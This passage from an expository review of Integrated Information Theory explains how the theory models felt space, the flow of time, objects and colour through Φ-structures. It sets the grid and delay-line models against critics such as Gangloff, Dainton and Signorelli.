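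Haun and Tononi then switched ON the four units c, d, e and f, as a bright patch in the visual field might. The same mechanisms still specified distinctions, but the number of these that extended in at least one direction fell from 117 to 75. Relations inside the lit patch mostly became stronger, while those between the patch and larger spots became weaker. They interpret this as a region that stands out more and has a less prominent location. A star in a dark sky doesn't obviously seem less definitely located than an equal patch of darkness, so the match with experience is loose. Haun and Tononi caution that the outcome depends strongly on the rule by which the units switch.

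Their model of attention leaves more of the structure intact. They made the same four units slightly more responsive while keeping the row OFF. This strengthened many of the relations involving those units, and 112 distinctions remained extended. They take the stronger relations to correspond to the way an attended region seems to stand out.

### Do people experience countless spots?

The account requires an enormous number of relations for even a dull experience. Using the 2019 definition, Haun and Tononi counted 7,976 relations between two distinctions and more than 870,000 among three in the row of eight units. A patch of cortex would have far more. Someone looking at a blank wall might reasonably deny experiencing all these relations.

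Haun and Tononi reply that a blank wall seems simple only because it is easy to describe to other people, who already know what space feels like. In their model, attending to the stretch cdef affects twelve distinctions, along with everything those distinctions overlap. They argue that inclusion, connection and fusion also hold among such bundles, so introspection can check the pattern at a coarse level. The claim that the match continues down to individual distinctions is then an inference from the explanation's success. But a much sparser structure could show the same coarse pattern, so introspection alone gives little support for the vast numbers of distinctions and relations that IIT posits.

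People can report and remember so little of a visual scene that many researchers think they take in only a few items and a rough summary of the rest. Haun, Tononi and colleagues (2017), in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?*, argued that this apparent sparseness is an illusion and that experimenters need to move beyond tests in which people choose between two answers. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, finding more richness with other methods than with these standard tests would do much to support everyday introspection.

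Grasso and colleagues cite Haun and Tononi's *The unfathomable richness of seeing* (2025), together with the 2019 paper, as a more detailed presentation of the account of space. The richness this account needs lies in the relations among places, which even a blank screen has. Most experiments measure a different kind of richness. Counting how many letters or objects people can recall from a brief display would therefore not settle whether experience has the richness the account needs.

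In *Low Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell considers how sparse the experiences of alien minds might be. An alien mind might experience things as spatially related without experiencing any particular relation between them, such as a definite distance or direction. Such an experience would be hard to describe as a complete field of spots. This possibility suggests that a full field of spots may not be essential to every experience of space, though it does not show that human vision is this sparse.

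### Was the description made to fit the grid?

There are reasons to suspect that it was. Tononi had already defended the idea of a conscious grid in 2014, five years before the paper on space. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that a main reason they chose space was that a plausible grid-like substrate was available. Overlapping stretches of a row also have inclusion, connection and fusion almost by construction.

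Gangloff (2022), in *On the constitution of the concept of space*, bases the objection on experience. He argues that the system of spots resembles the mathematical definition of a topological space, and that people construct such systems to locate objects. The spots remain available after the objects are gone, so someone who examines a white screen finds them there and forgets constructing them. On this view, Haun and Tononi describe a learned way of analysing space and mistake it for how space feels.

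Haun and Tononi anticipate the comparison with mathematics. They reply that people developed geometry, topology and the theory of parts and wholes from their own experience of space, so we should expect a resemblance. They add that the mathematics counts any combination of points as a part, whereas IIT counts only those for which the system has an irreducible cause and effect. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the spots were there before anyone learned to look for them. Haun and Tononi concede that nobody can attend to a spot without also seeing it as an instance of the concept "spot".

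Gangloff also notes that any collection of things can be given a topology in which every subset counts as a region. If a system had a distinction for every subset of its units, then inclusion, connection and fusion would hold throughout, apart from the exceptions at the extremes. But all units would be equally far apart, just as the three units in a row lost their order once every pair had an effect. The three relations that define extendedness therefore do not guarantee anything like felt space. They are still a demanding test in practice, since none of the scrambled network's 153 distinctions passed.

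The best answer to the objection that IIT's account of space was fitted to descriptions of spots would be evidence that does not depend on those descriptions. Such evidence could come from testing the account's prediction that changing the strength of connections in visual cortex should change how far apart things look, which researchers have begun to do.

### Rival accounts of felt space

Haun and Tononi found few explicit rivals to their account, because most research on space is about how the brain locates things and guides movement. William James, an early exception, held that extendedness is a basic feeling like pain, with no structure that could explain it.

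Haun and Tononi object to the more common assumption that experience gets its spatial structure from the world, which the brain represents in its maps. They point out that someone can dream of a starry sky with no sky in view. The world may have shaped the brain in the past, but they want to know what corresponds to the feeling of space during the dream. Appealing to current brain activity does not satisfy them either, because researchers can read the position of a stimulus just as well from a digital camera's sensor as from activity in the visual cortex.

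For Haun and Tononi, only the unfolded structure, and not the wiring, has a separate item for each distance in the visual field. A unit at a higher level of the visual system can collect signals from two neighbours and so register that they are close together. But no unit registers that a is two steps from c and six steps from g, and the same is true of nearly every other distance. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi support this argument with two model networks that perform the same visual tasks. Only the network with connections between neighbours has an extended structure.

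Gangloff starts instead from action and proposes that space is fundamentally the possibility of movement. The gap between two trees is a space because a person can walk through it, and an object looks farther away the more would have to change before the person could touch it. He contrasts moving a slide under a microscope with playing a virtual-reality game. Both let a person change a picture by acting on it, but only in the game does the player feel present in a space. This account addresses depth and the sense of being somewhere, which Haun and Tononi leave out. It does less to explain why a plain blue sky looks spread out to someone lying still, since Gangloff finds that such a sky gives no sense of distance.

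Functional accounts explain felt space by what a person can do, such as pointing to a star or judging which of two stars is closer to a third. Haun and Tononi object that people make these judgments one at a time, whereas the whole field is present at once. A computer could store the coordinates of a few bright dots and calculate any distance between them when asked, but the distances would not exist in it before then. A functionalist can answer that human experience may be like this too. If a person works out how far apart two stars are only when wondering about it, the brain does not need to contain anything corresponding to that distance beforehand, and most of the relations in the grid would explain nothing in experience.

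## How does IIT explain why time feels as if it flows?

A row of units gives felt space an order but no direction, and time needs a direction because a melody played backwards is a different melody. Unlike space, time also raises the problem that if a listener's experience of one note ends and her experience of the next begins, each experience contains only one note, so their order is in neither. William James made this point in 1890 when he distinguished a succession of feelings from a feeling of succession. IIT's account places the feeling of succession inside a single experience, by which Grasso and colleagues mean the shortest snapshot of consciousness, not a process that unfolds over time.

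Renzo Comolatti, Matteo Grasso and Giulio Tononi developed the account in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, a 2024 preprint published in *iScience* in 2025. As with space, they first described the experience and then looked for a network whose Φ-structure has matching properties.

### Moments that slip away

Their example is the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, three short notes and a long one. When the fourth note sounds, the first three are still present to the listener as having just gone by, but she would have to recall the silence before them. The experienced present therefore covers a short stretch, from a "now" to a "then", which philosophers call the specious present. Estimates of its length run from about 300 milliseconds to 3 seconds, though James allowed up to 12 seconds.

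A moment is any part of this stretch that a listener can single out, such as one note, a pause, or two notes with the pause between them. The shortest moments are instants, which last 10 to 60 milliseconds according to experiments on flicker and on the order of stimuli. Like spots, moments do not depend on what fills them, and time seems to pass even in silence.

Directedness distinguishes a moment from a spot. A moment seems to slip away from the now towards the then, which is the opposite of how people usually draw time, as an arrow from the present into the future. Comolatti and his co-authors use "flow" only for this slipping away, not for how fast it seems to happen.

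Moments include, connect and fuse as spots do, but each of these relations has a direction. In the Beethoven example, notes 2 to 4 are included forward in the whole phrase because they lie inside it and share its end. Notes 1 to 3 are included backward because they share its beginning. These two moments overlap on notes 2 and 3, which are also a moment, and notes 1 to 3 are the predecessor because they reach further towards the then. The two moments fuse into the phrase and nothing more. As with space, the whole present and single instants are exceptions.

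### A grid with a preferred direction

Comolatti and colleagues modelled a row of seven units, a to g, with D and G ON and the rest OFF. They assumed that the row belongs to a larger complex. Each unit connects to itself with strength 0.3, to its neighbour on the a side with strength 0.6 and to its neighbour on the g side with strength 0.1. Influence therefore runs mainly from g towards a. The g end represents now and the a end represents then.

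Sensory input can force a unit to switch. Otherwise, the probability that unit $k$ will be ON at the next step is

$$p(\text{ON}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-s_k \sum_j w_{kj}\, I_j\, I_j^*\right)}$$

where $s_k$ is the unit's current state (+1 for ON, −1 for OFF), $w_{kj}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$, $I_j$ is the current state of unit $j$, and $I_j^*$ is the state of unit $j$ whose consequences the researchers want to know. The current states appear in the formula because the model assumes that connections adapt within milliseconds to support whatever pattern the senses have imposed.

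With these strengths, a unit in the middle of the row keeps its state 73% of the time if it and its neighbours start from their current states. Reversing the state of the neighbour on the a side lowers this only to 69%, but reversing the state of the neighbour on the g side lowers it to 45%.

Of the 127 possible mechanisms, 79 specify distinctions. The simplest illustration of how these differ from the distinctions of space, given by Grasso and colleagues, is the mechanism CDE. In a directed grid, its cause is over DE and its effect is over CD, whereas in an undirected grid both would be over CDE. The cause and effect probably differ in the directed grid because the strong connections run from E to D and from D to C, so D and E exert most of the influence within this group and C and D receive most of it. The cause and effect share D, but the cause extends one unit further towards now and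 the effect one unit further towards then, an asymmetry that IIT treats as the physical counterpart of a moment slipping away.

The same pattern holds for longer stretches of the seven-unit row. Small letters again mark units that are OFF.

| Mechanism | Cause (towards now) | Effect (towards then) |
|---|---|---|
| cDe | De | cD |
| bcDe | cDe | bcD |
| cDef | Def | cDe |
| bcDef | cDef | bcDe |

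The cause of bcDef covers c, D, e and f, so it includes both the cause and the effect of cDef. The effect of bcDef lacks f, so it includes the effect of cDef but not its cause. The distinction cDef therefore lies inside bcDef on the now side. By the same reasoning, bcDe lies inside bcDef on the then side.

Which of cDef and bcDe comes first depends on how the effect of each overlaps with the cause of the other. The effect of cDef covers exactly the same units as the cause of bcDe, whereas the effect of bcDe and the cause of cDef share only D. This makes bcDe the predecessor and cDef the successor. They connect on cDe and fuse into bcDef.

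The direction depends entirely on the relation's faces. The joint purview of this pair is c, D and e, which would be the same in an undirected grid. Since a relation's strength does not depend on which causes overlap which effects, the direction in which time flows can be read from the structure but not from the sum Φ.

The match with experience covers only part of what the grid specifies. Comolatti and colleagues base their account on the distinctions that come from unbroken stretches of units, which make up nearly a third of the 79, and they consider only relations between pairs. IIT requires the remaining distinctions to contribute to the experience as well, and it is unclear what they would add to the feeling of time. Haun and Tononi compared their row for space with a scrambled network. Comolatti and colleagues instead compare directed and undirected grids, which shows what direction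 adds but not how many other networks would also produce a flow.

### Duration and interval

Other features of felt time follow from these relations, much as size and distance did for space. A moment's period consists of the moments it includes, and its location consists of the larger moments that include it. Its duration is the number of instants it includes, so a moment that covers more of the row lasts longer. Its boundary is its shortest predecessor and its shortest successor.

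The interval between two moments is the shortest moment that connects to both by partly overlapping each. This works better than Haun and Tononi's rule for distance, which used the smallest spot that includes both and so put large touching spots further apart than small ones. In an idealised row of eight units, a to h, where every unbroken stretch is a moment, de is the shortest stretch that connects cd and ef. It is also the shortest that connects abcd and efgh, so the two touching pairs are equally close, as they should be. Tononi and Boly now describe distance in space the same way.

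### How a brief state can hold a longer present

Activity moves along a second chain of seven units outside the complex, not along the seven grid units themselves. This chain works as a delay line. A sound first activates the unit below G, and the activity then moves one unit towards a about every 30 milliseconds. Each unit of the delay line switches the grid unit above it ON or OFF. When D and G are both ON, the tone at G has just arrived, and the tone at D arrived three steps, or about 90 milliseconds, earlier.

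At any moment, the grid holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds (seven units at 30 milliseconds each), but the Φ-structure belongs to a single state that lasts about 30 milliseconds. On this account, a person experiences the whole succession of two tones during those 30 milliseconds. As the clock advances, new states specify new structures, in which the same tones lie nearer the "then".

Northoff and Zilio (2022) raised a related worry before this account existed. They took IIT to place experience at 100 to 300 milliseconds, and objected that so short a timescale leaves open how one content relates to others over time. The grid partly answers this objection by separating how long a state lasts from how much time it seems to cover, but it needs long rows to do so. With states of 30 milliseconds, a row would need 100 units to cover a present of 3 seconds, and 400 to cover James's 12 seconds.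 In *Time consciousness* (2021), Kent and Wittmann hold that the experienced present lasts several seconds, and that the brief processing steps within it are not conscious.

In this model, the felt direction of time comes from the connections within the grid, while the order of the sounds comes from the delay line outside it. If the grid's connections ran the other way and the delay line stayed the same, the newest sound would arrive at the end that feels like "then". Comolatti and colleagues expect felt time to match the order of events well enough in a brain that is well adapted to its surroundings, but with some flexibility. For example, a later stimulus can change how people experience an earlier one, which is possible if higher areas can still alter units near the "then" end.

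They also suggest why people feel located in the now. Neurons at that end may have denser connections to areas that control action, and so take part in far more relations. The feeling of what comes next might depend on grids in higher areas that extend past the now. Neither suggestion is based on a computed network.

### What the account predicts

If the account is right, a longer grid should give a longer present, other things being equal. Doubling the row from seven to fourteen units would extend the present from about 210 to 420 milliseconds. The length of an instant should match the time step at which the complex has the highest φ_s. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for finding the unit size and time step that maximise φ_s. But the 30-millisecond figure for the brain is still an assumption, chosen because it fits experiments on instants.

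Stimulating neurons near the now end should make a sound seem to happen now, while stimulating those near the then end should make it seem to have happened slightly earlier. It seems to follow that stimulating both ends at once should make a person experience two sounds, one after the other. Theories on which the experienced order of events depends on the order of brain events would instead predict two simultaneous sounds.

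The most distinctive prediction is that changing the strength of connections within the grid should change the felt flow of time even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that such changes could explain why time seems to slow down or speed up with strong emotion, deep meditation or drugs. These cases are weak evidence by themselves. *Physiological Arousal and Its Effects on Time Perception* (2026), a systematic review, lists emotion, ageing, drugs, illness and body temperature among the things that distort felt time, and all of these can alter brain activity as well as connections. The account defines duration and interval but not speed, so it does not specify which changes in the structure would make time seem slower and which would make it seem faster.

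No experiment appears to have tested any of these predictions. In their 2026 list of IIT's predictions, Grasso and colleagues cite experiments on space but none on time. Nobody knows where the grids are, which is a basic obstacle to testing. Tononi and Boly say there is "no clear evidence" about which neurons support the feeling of flow. They expect directed grids in areas that process sound, speech and music, and perhaps in those that process movement. Detailed maps of the connections between individual neurons could show whether such grids exist.

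Neurons can track time without making people feel it pass. Some cells in the brainstem register microsecond differences between sounds at the two ears, and a group of cells in the hypothalamus keeps track of the time of day, but people feel neither. According to IIT, this is because these cells lie outside the complex, so a directed grid could account for the feeling of flow only if it were part of the complex.

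### Other views of the specious present

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, also placed succession within the experience of each moment. For him, a listener has an impression of the current note together with "retentions" of the notes just past and "protentions" of those about to come. IIT keeps the idea that a brief experience can contain a longer present, and adds a physical structure for it. But it may lose the difference in quality between what is just past and what is new, which Bogotá and Djebbara (2023) stress in their reading of Husserl in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology*. In the grid, an earlier tone differs from a later one mainly in its place in the structure. A defender of IIT can reply that all quality is structure, so a difference in place is a difference in quality. But this reply assumes that quality is identical to structure, which the account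 of time is meant to support.

On extensional views, an experience of succession itself takes time. In his 2023 commentary *Physical time within human time*, the philosopher Barry Dainton finds it most plausible that the present is a single experience lasting perhaps a second or less of ordinary time, with parts that belong together. An attraction of this view is that experience is spread out in time just as it seems to be. Comolatti and colleagues object that it is unclear how parts that exist at different times could physically overlap. IIT's relations do require the causes and effects to belong to one state. *Experience and Time* rejects extended experiences for a different reason, that they would make what someone experiences depend implausibly on the future. Halfway through a one-second experience, for example, what the person is undergoing would depend partly on the next half second.

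In snapshot theories, consciousness is a series of brief experiences, like the frames of a film, with no extended present. In the dynamic version, which Valtteri Arstila and Simon Prosser have defended, a single snapshot can present something as moving without presenting where it was before. In IIT, experiences are also brief and replace one another, but each one includes earlier and later moments and the relations between them. A pure feeling of motion would be a simpler explanation for seeing a ball fly past. It is less helpful for explaining how we hear a musical phrase, because the listener seems to have several notes in mind at once and in a definite order.

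### Can a static structure feel like flow?

Tononi and Boly say that felt time is a "static" structure, in which nothing moves or changes. The obvious objection is that such a structure cannot be a feeling of flow. Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan made a version of this objection in *In search of lost time*, before IIT had an account of time. They argued that the theory treats the continuity, flow and extent of experience as illusions, even though it claims that experience and causal structure are identical. *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology* warns that diagrams can lead people to treat time as a thing instead of a continuous process. That warning applies here too, because a directed grid can look like a row of spots with arrows added.

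Many theories of the brain can easily explain why time feels as if it flows, because a representation need not share the properties of what it represents. The word "long", for example, is short. This explanation is not open to IIT, which claims that the Φ-structure is the experience and does not merely represent something, so the flow must be present in the structure itself.

IIT's answer starts from William James's distinction between a succession of feelings and a feeling of succession. The change from one experience to the next cannot be the flow people feel, because no experience contains both unless the later one includes something of the earlier. The feeling of succession must therefore be present within a single experience. There, it can only take the form of an order with a direction.

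A static structure may well be able to contain succession. James's point gives some reason to think so, though Dainton would answer that a single experience lasting a second can also contain both notes. But even if a static structure can contain succession, it doesn't follow that an order with a direction feels like passing. The alphabet and a family tree both have a direction, but neither seems to flow.

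IIT supports the further claim by arguing that the properties of the structure match those of felt time one by one. The match is weakest for the direction of time, which matters most here. Each distinction has a cause side and an effect side, so the structure has two different ends even without an outside observer to tell them apart. But nothing in the overlaps explains why the effect side should feel like the past. Causes normally come before their effects, so someone who saw only the structure might just as well have guessed that the cause side feels like the past.

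Singhal and colleagues also object that IIT picks out a single timescale, whereas people experience short events nested within longer ones. The directed grid partly answers this objection, because its moments range from an instant to the whole present. Singhal and colleagues propose adding an axiom for time. Comolatti and colleagues agree that flow needs a physical explanation but deny that it is essential to experience, citing reports of timeless states in deep meditation and under psychedelic drugs. Those reports are debatable evidence, since a person who loses track of how long an experience lasted may call it timeless even if it seemed to flow.

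The account also implies that if a grid entered the right state for 30 milliseconds, there would be a complete experience of notes slipping into the past, even if no sound came before that state and no experience followed it. This is hard to check by introspection. Extensional theorists would deny it, because they hold that an experience of succession could not fit into so short a time.

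## How far does the account reach objects, colours and other qualities?

Grids can at best account for an empty visual field and a silent present. Someone who reads a word also sees that the letters are of a familiar kind and that they are black, and the explanatory identity requires both of these to have a counterpart in the Φ-structure. Grasso and colleagues describe IIT's account of objects as still under development, and for colour they offer only a direction for research.

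### Seeing a mark as an S

A child who cannot read sees an "s" as some curved marks at a place on the page. Once she learns the letter, she sees the curves as a single shape, and after she has seen capital, italic and handwritten versions, she sees each of them as an S. Grasso and colleagues use this example to distinguish configurations from concepts. A configuration binds features, here several curved edges, into this particular s, while a concept binds this s to the class of other marks that would count as an S. In IIT, an object is a configuration bound to a concept, so letters count as objects just as mugs do.

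A configuration requires all its features together (a conjunction), whereas a concept requires only one of its configurations (a disjunction). The network proposed in IIT for objects is therefore a tree. Units that respond to edges feed units that switch ON only for the right combination of edges, and these feed a single unit at the root, which switches ON if any of them is ON. The ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas important for recognising things, looks roughly like this, with cells at higher levels that respond to faces or to particular concepts. In IIT, the resulting Φ-fold is called a conceptual hierarchy.

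Inclusion, connection and fusion are supposed to hold for objects too, in a hierarchical form. These relations are defined exactly for space, in terms of overlapping causes and effects, but Tononi and Boly explain them only informally for objects. They argue that an "A" could not feel like a letter unless it belonged to a wider set of letters, just as a spot could not feel "here" without other places around it. They leave the exact overlaps to later work.

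IIT 4.0 makes that work harder, because each distinction has exactly one cause state. The S-unit is general because any of several configurations could have switched it ON. But if the cause in its distinction is the one active configuration, the distinction includes this s and none of the alternatives. The alternatives would have to be included through other distinctions, perhaps those of the configuration units that are OFF, and a full account has to show which relations make those units a class.

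The wiring also limits which concepts a complex can have. Tononi and Boly note that no system can specify every concept that can be defined over its own states. For example, three binary units have eight joint states and so 256 possible sets of states, but only seven subsets of the units could serve as mechanisms.

Brain damage provides some evidence that features and objects can be experienced separately. People with one form of agnosia, usually after damage to high-level visual areas, can copy a drawing accurately without recognising what it shows. Conversely, a patient with damage to low-level visual areas reported a vague feeling of something moving but denied seeing anything. These cases fit a hierarchy of features and objects, but also almost any theory in which the brain processes features before objects, so they do not favour Φ-structures in particular.

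Another possible interpretation of the reading example is that learning to read changes what the child can do with a mark, such as name it or notice a misprint, more than how the mark looks. IIT's account requires the concept to be part of how the "s" feels. Tononi and Boly concede that the experience of a face is harder to break down through introspection than that of space or time.

### A network that detects segments

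*Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, by William Mayner, Bjørn Juel and Tononi, contains the nearest thing to a computed object, a model with 13 units in three levels. Eight units form a row like the one for space, and each copies one sensory input. Above them are four detectors, each connected to five neighbouring units of the row. A detector switches ON if its five units form what the researchers call a segment, with two or three units in the middle ON and the rest OFF (01110, 01100 or 00110). A single unit at the top, M, switches ON if any detector does.

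With all its units OFF and no sensory input, the network had 115 distinctions, 54,432 relations and a Φ of 404.44. These numbers come from a sample of the structure, because unfolding all of it was infeasible even for 13 units. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that the network was a complex. They state that the upper levels capture the notion of an object, but leave the demonstration to a later paper. Each detector accepts any of three patterns and so already performs a small disjunction, which makes the detectors an imperfect example of configurations.

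### Is meaning inside the structure?

The model's main purpose was to illustrate a claim about meaning. Mayner, Juel and Tononi propose that a stimulus only triggers a state of the complex, rather than carrying information that the brain decodes, as is usually thought. In their account, the connections within the complex determine what the state means. The meaning of an experience is then the same as its feeling, and a dream of a face means the same as the sight of one if the complex is in the same state with the same connections.

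They compared the network, B1, with a second one, B2, whose detectors respond to an odd number of central ON units (01110 or 00100). A stimulus containing 01110 put both networks into the same state across all 13 units, but their Φ-structures differed, especially around the active detector and M. The networks differed only in how their detectors would have responded to other patterns, since B1's would also have responded to 01100 and B2's to 00100. According to IIT, B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment and B2 as a "centred odd" pattern.

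The researchers measure how far a stimulus is responsible for the state of a group of units with a triggering coefficient:

$$t = \frac{\log_2 (p/q)}{\log_2 (1/q)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the group's state given the stimulus, and $q$ is its average probability over all possible stimuli. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guarantees the state and 0 if it does not make the state more likely. For M in B1, one stimulus with a segment gave a coefficient of 0.83, which corresponds to a rise in the probability of M being ON from about 44% to about 87%. Weighting every distinction and relation by such coefficients identifies the part of the structure that the stimulus triggered, which counts as perception. In a dream the coefficients would be close to zero.

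On this view, meaning does not require anything in the world that matches it. The researchers gave B1 three adjacent ON inputs from each of three sources: a process that produces segments of three, a chance overlap of two segments of two, and pure noise. The network entered the same state each time, so it had the same Φ-structure and, according to IIT, the same meaning. Negro (2024), in *Consciousness and Content*, considers this account a natural partner for phenomenal intentionality theory, the view that what mental states are about derives from consciousness. He thinks proponents of the two theories could work together to refine IIT as a theory of mental content.

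Like the coin-counting circuits, the two networks show that identical activity can go with different Φ-structures. The calculation does not show that either structure means "segment", a label that comes from the researchers, who designed the detectors. A harder test would be to give someone only the Φ-structure and ask which category it contains. This might be possible for B1, because the detectors respond to patterns in a row that belongs to the network. It is much less clear how anyone would recognise "face" or "friend" in a structure without knowing what usually triggers it.

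A well-adapted brain should still have meanings that suit its surroundings. The researchers call this matching, and measure it by how much richer and more varied the triggered structures are for stimuli from an environment than for random stimuli. In 32 trials of four stimuli each, B1 matched better with an environment full of segments, and B2 with one full of centred odd patterns. Since the researchers had wired each network for its own environment, the result shows that the measure works as intended, but not that learning or evolution increases matching.

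### Kernels for colour and pitch

People can tell red from orange and judge red to be more like orange than like blue, but they cannot find parts in redness. The same is true of the pitch of a tone. In IIT, such qualities are called narrow qualia. The conjecture is that each corresponds to a kernel, a compact sub-structure specified by a small, tightly interconnected group of units called a clique.

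For colour, Tononi and Boly suggest cliques of colour-opponent minicolumns in early visual cortex. Minicolumns are narrow columns of neurons, and in colour-opponent ones, some colours excite the neurons and the opposite colours inhibit them. The same local arrangement of cooperation and competition would recur at every node of the grid for visual space. Its wiring would make the quality a colour rather than a sound, and its current state would determine the hue. Researchers would have to map the connections of a clique, or train a simulated network on natural images, and then unfold the result.

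The kernels would then have to account for why hues resemble one another as they do, how hue relates to saturation and brightness, and why each hue is unique. For red and green to be unique, the clique that supports them cannot be wired perfectly symmetrically. If a clique had just two units that inhibited each other equally strongly, the state with only the first ON would have the same structure as the state with only the second ON, apart from the units' names, and IIT would have to count them as the same quality. For the same reason, Tononi and Boly reject the "inverted spectrum", the scenario in which one person sees red where another sees green although the two are otherwise alike.

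They also suggest why introspection finds no structure within a hue. Attention can make the neurons in a patch of the grid more responsive, but the brain may be unable to do this for selected neurons within a clique. An experimenter might be able to do it from outside and test whether the colour changes.

Grasso and colleagues call the account of narrow qualia "a proof of concept and an open research program". "Proof of concept" is generous, because the term normally means that a small version works, and neither their work nor Tononi and Boly's reports unfolding a clique. Tononi and Boly write that IIT's research programme has not yet attempted to account for these qualities.

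### How a colour gets its place

A red tomato has a hue, a location and a shape, and is an instance of the concept "red". IIT binds these contents through relations rather than a separate mechanism. A hue would belong to a place because the distinctions of its kernel overlap with those of the spots there. Tononi and Boly give the example of a dream of a red spot on a dark background, in which the grid accounts for the extended field, the active cliques specify red kernels, and the cliques everywhere else specify black ones.

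Overlap alone cannot explain why a place looks red. The spot that covers the entire visual field also covers the nodes with red kernels, so its distinction would presumably overlap with those kernels, yet the entire field does not look red. The account needs a further condition, perhaps that a spot has a hue only if kernels of that hue fill all of it. Nobody can check such a condition until someone unfolds a grid together with its cliques.

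Pain shows how many parts a familiar content might have. Tononi and Boly consider a full account premature, but they offer this rough breakdown of a burning pain in a fingertip:

| Aspect of the pain | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|
| Burning quality | A kernel from a clique in an area for touch |
| Location in the fingertip | Part of the spatial structure of a grid in that area |
| Lasting through the present | Part of the temporal structure of a directed grid |
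| Mattering to oneself | The concept "myself" |
| Unpleasantness | The concept "bad" |
| Urge to withdraw | A concept for action |

People with pain asymbolia can tell painful stimuli from others but do not find them unpleasant, which suggests that the unpleasantness is a separate part of the experience, but not that it is a concept. A newborn's pain seems to feel bad without the newborn having any general idea of badness, so IIT would need to use "concept" in a broad sense here.

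### Does the inference from space to colour go through?

Hendren et al. (2024), in *IIT Wiki*, list introspection as the first step of IIT's method. Colour offers introspection nothing to start from, so Tononi and Boly propose to work backwards, by an "inference from a good explanation":

1. Φ-structures account for the feel of space, time and objects.
2. The best explanation of this success is that all quality is structure.
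3. Colour is a quality, so it too must be a structure, even if nobody can detect it from within.
4. Unfolding the right cliques should therefore reveal what that structure is.

IIT's account of objects is unfinished, and its account of time is untested. Even if the accounts of space, time and objects all succeeded, someone could still hold that space and time are structures while hues are simple qualities that fill them. This view is compatible with IIT's claims about grids, so even a perfect account of space would not count against it. Researchers also chose space, time and objects because people can find parts in them through introspection, so they are a poor sample for deciding whether qualities without noticeable parts have hidden ones.

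The composition axiom does not settle whether redness itself has parts either, because a uniformly red field satisfies the axiom through its many spots. The proposed limit on attention explains why people would miss the structure of a hue if it had one, but they would also find none if the hue had no structure.

IIT uses one principle for every quality, whereas the rival view has to say what a simple hue is and how it is connected to the brain. This economy is a good reason to investigate cliques, but not yet a reason to believe that kernels are colours. Evidence for that would have to come from predictions about colour itself. Grasso and colleagues suggest comparing kernels with people's judgments of how similar colours look. A match would help, but patterns of neural activity might predict the same similarities. The evidence would be stronger if changing the connections within a clique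 altered the hue a person saw while the same neurons kept firing in the same way.

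## What does it mean to say that an experience is identical to a Φ-structure?

IIT's proposals for colour and pitch depend on the explanatory identity, because its case for a hidden structure in redness rests on the claim that all quality is structure. The identity is between an experience and the Φ-structure of a complex. According to *The Fundamental Identity*, a page of the IIT Wiki, the two should correspond one-to-one, down to individual distinctions and relations.

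### What is identical to what

IIT identifies an experience with a Φ-structure, not with the brain or any part of it. The same neurons specify different Φ-structures when their state changes, so the neurons cannot be the experience. Their activity cannot be the experience either, because the segment-detecting networks B1 and B2 were in the same state but had different structures. The coin-counting circuits rule out function in a similar way. Ellia and colleagues describe a structure as an entity that exists here and now, rather than a process that does something over time.

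The identity implies many correspondences between an experience and its Φ-structure. When a face vanishes from experience, a densely related Φ-fold should vanish from the structure. Experiences that feel alike should have similar structures, and a more vivid experience should have a structure with some feature that corresponds to the vividness.

The identity includes nothing outside the complex, which Lopez and Montemayor (2025) find odd in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*. They argue that facing a tiger is a more informative experience than dreaming of one because the surroundings supply its detail, whereas in IIT only the causal power of the complex over itself counts. But if the dream tiger has less detail, its Φ-structure should too, and IIT can account for the difference without the surroundings. If the two experiences are equally detailed, the accuracy of the waking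 one matters for the person's safety but not obviously for how it feels. Lopez and Montemayor also take a system's intrinsic information to measure how detailed its contents are. In IIT 4.0, that number describes the system as a whole, and the detail lies in the distinctions and relations.

### Identity, correlation and shared form

Neuroscientists often look for the neural correlates of an experience, the smallest set of brain mechanisms sufficient for it. A correlate can accompany an experience without being identical to it. For example, researchers can partly decode what someone sees from brain activity, but decoding does not explain why seeing feels the way it does.

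*The Fundamental Identity* compares IIT's claim to the discovery that water is H₂O. If two things are identical, they share every property, but a statement of their identity is still informative when its two terms differ in sense. "Water" picks out a clear liquid that boils and freezes, while "H₂O" picks out molecules whose interactions explain the boiling and freezing. In IIT, "experience" picks something out from within, and "Φ-structure" picks out the same thing through observation and manipulation. IIT's proponents acknowledge that this identity is unusual, since other scientific identities have an objective description on both sides.

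Identity is also a stronger claim than isomorphism, which is a one-to-one match in form between two different things. A musical score and a recording can match note for note, but one can still ask why they match. If an experience and a Φ-structure are one thing, that question does not arise, and neither does the question of how the brain "generates" experience. But an experiment that found a perfect match would support isomorphism just as well as identity, so the reason to prefer identity is that it is the simpler explanation.

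Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience, but its explanation may not be mechanistic*, object that IIT explains in the wrong direction. In successful scientific identities, the more fundamental side explains the other. H₂O explains water and reveals what water really is, much as a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. IIT holds that experience is what fundamentally exists and that the physical world is inferred from within it, yet it explains experience in physical terms. They suggest reversing the explanation, so that the structure of felt space would explain why the neural mechanism is a grid.

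*The Fundamental Identity* rejects the view that the explanation reduces experience to something else, and never claims that an experience is "nothing but" a Φ-structure. This answers the charge of reduction but not the complaint about direction. The problem seems to come from IIT's metaphysics more than from the match between experience and structure. As Signorelli and colleagues observe, a physicalist could keep IIT's explanatory framework and drop the claim that experience comes first.

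### Absolute and relational qualities

Structuralist views of consciousness give structure a central role in what experiences are or in how to study them. Lopez and Montemayor distinguish ontic structuralism, which identifies experiences with structures, from epistemic structuralism, which uses structure as a guide to neural correlates. They find that IIT has much in common with both.

Many structuralists focus on the relations between different experiences. On a strict version of this view, red is whatever stands in red's relations to the other colours, such as being closer to orange than to blue. Grasso and colleagues instead hold that an experience is what it is "in an absolute sense", because of the distinctions and relations within it. On their account, red and orange each have their own structure, and the similarity between the two colours follows from the similarity between those structures.

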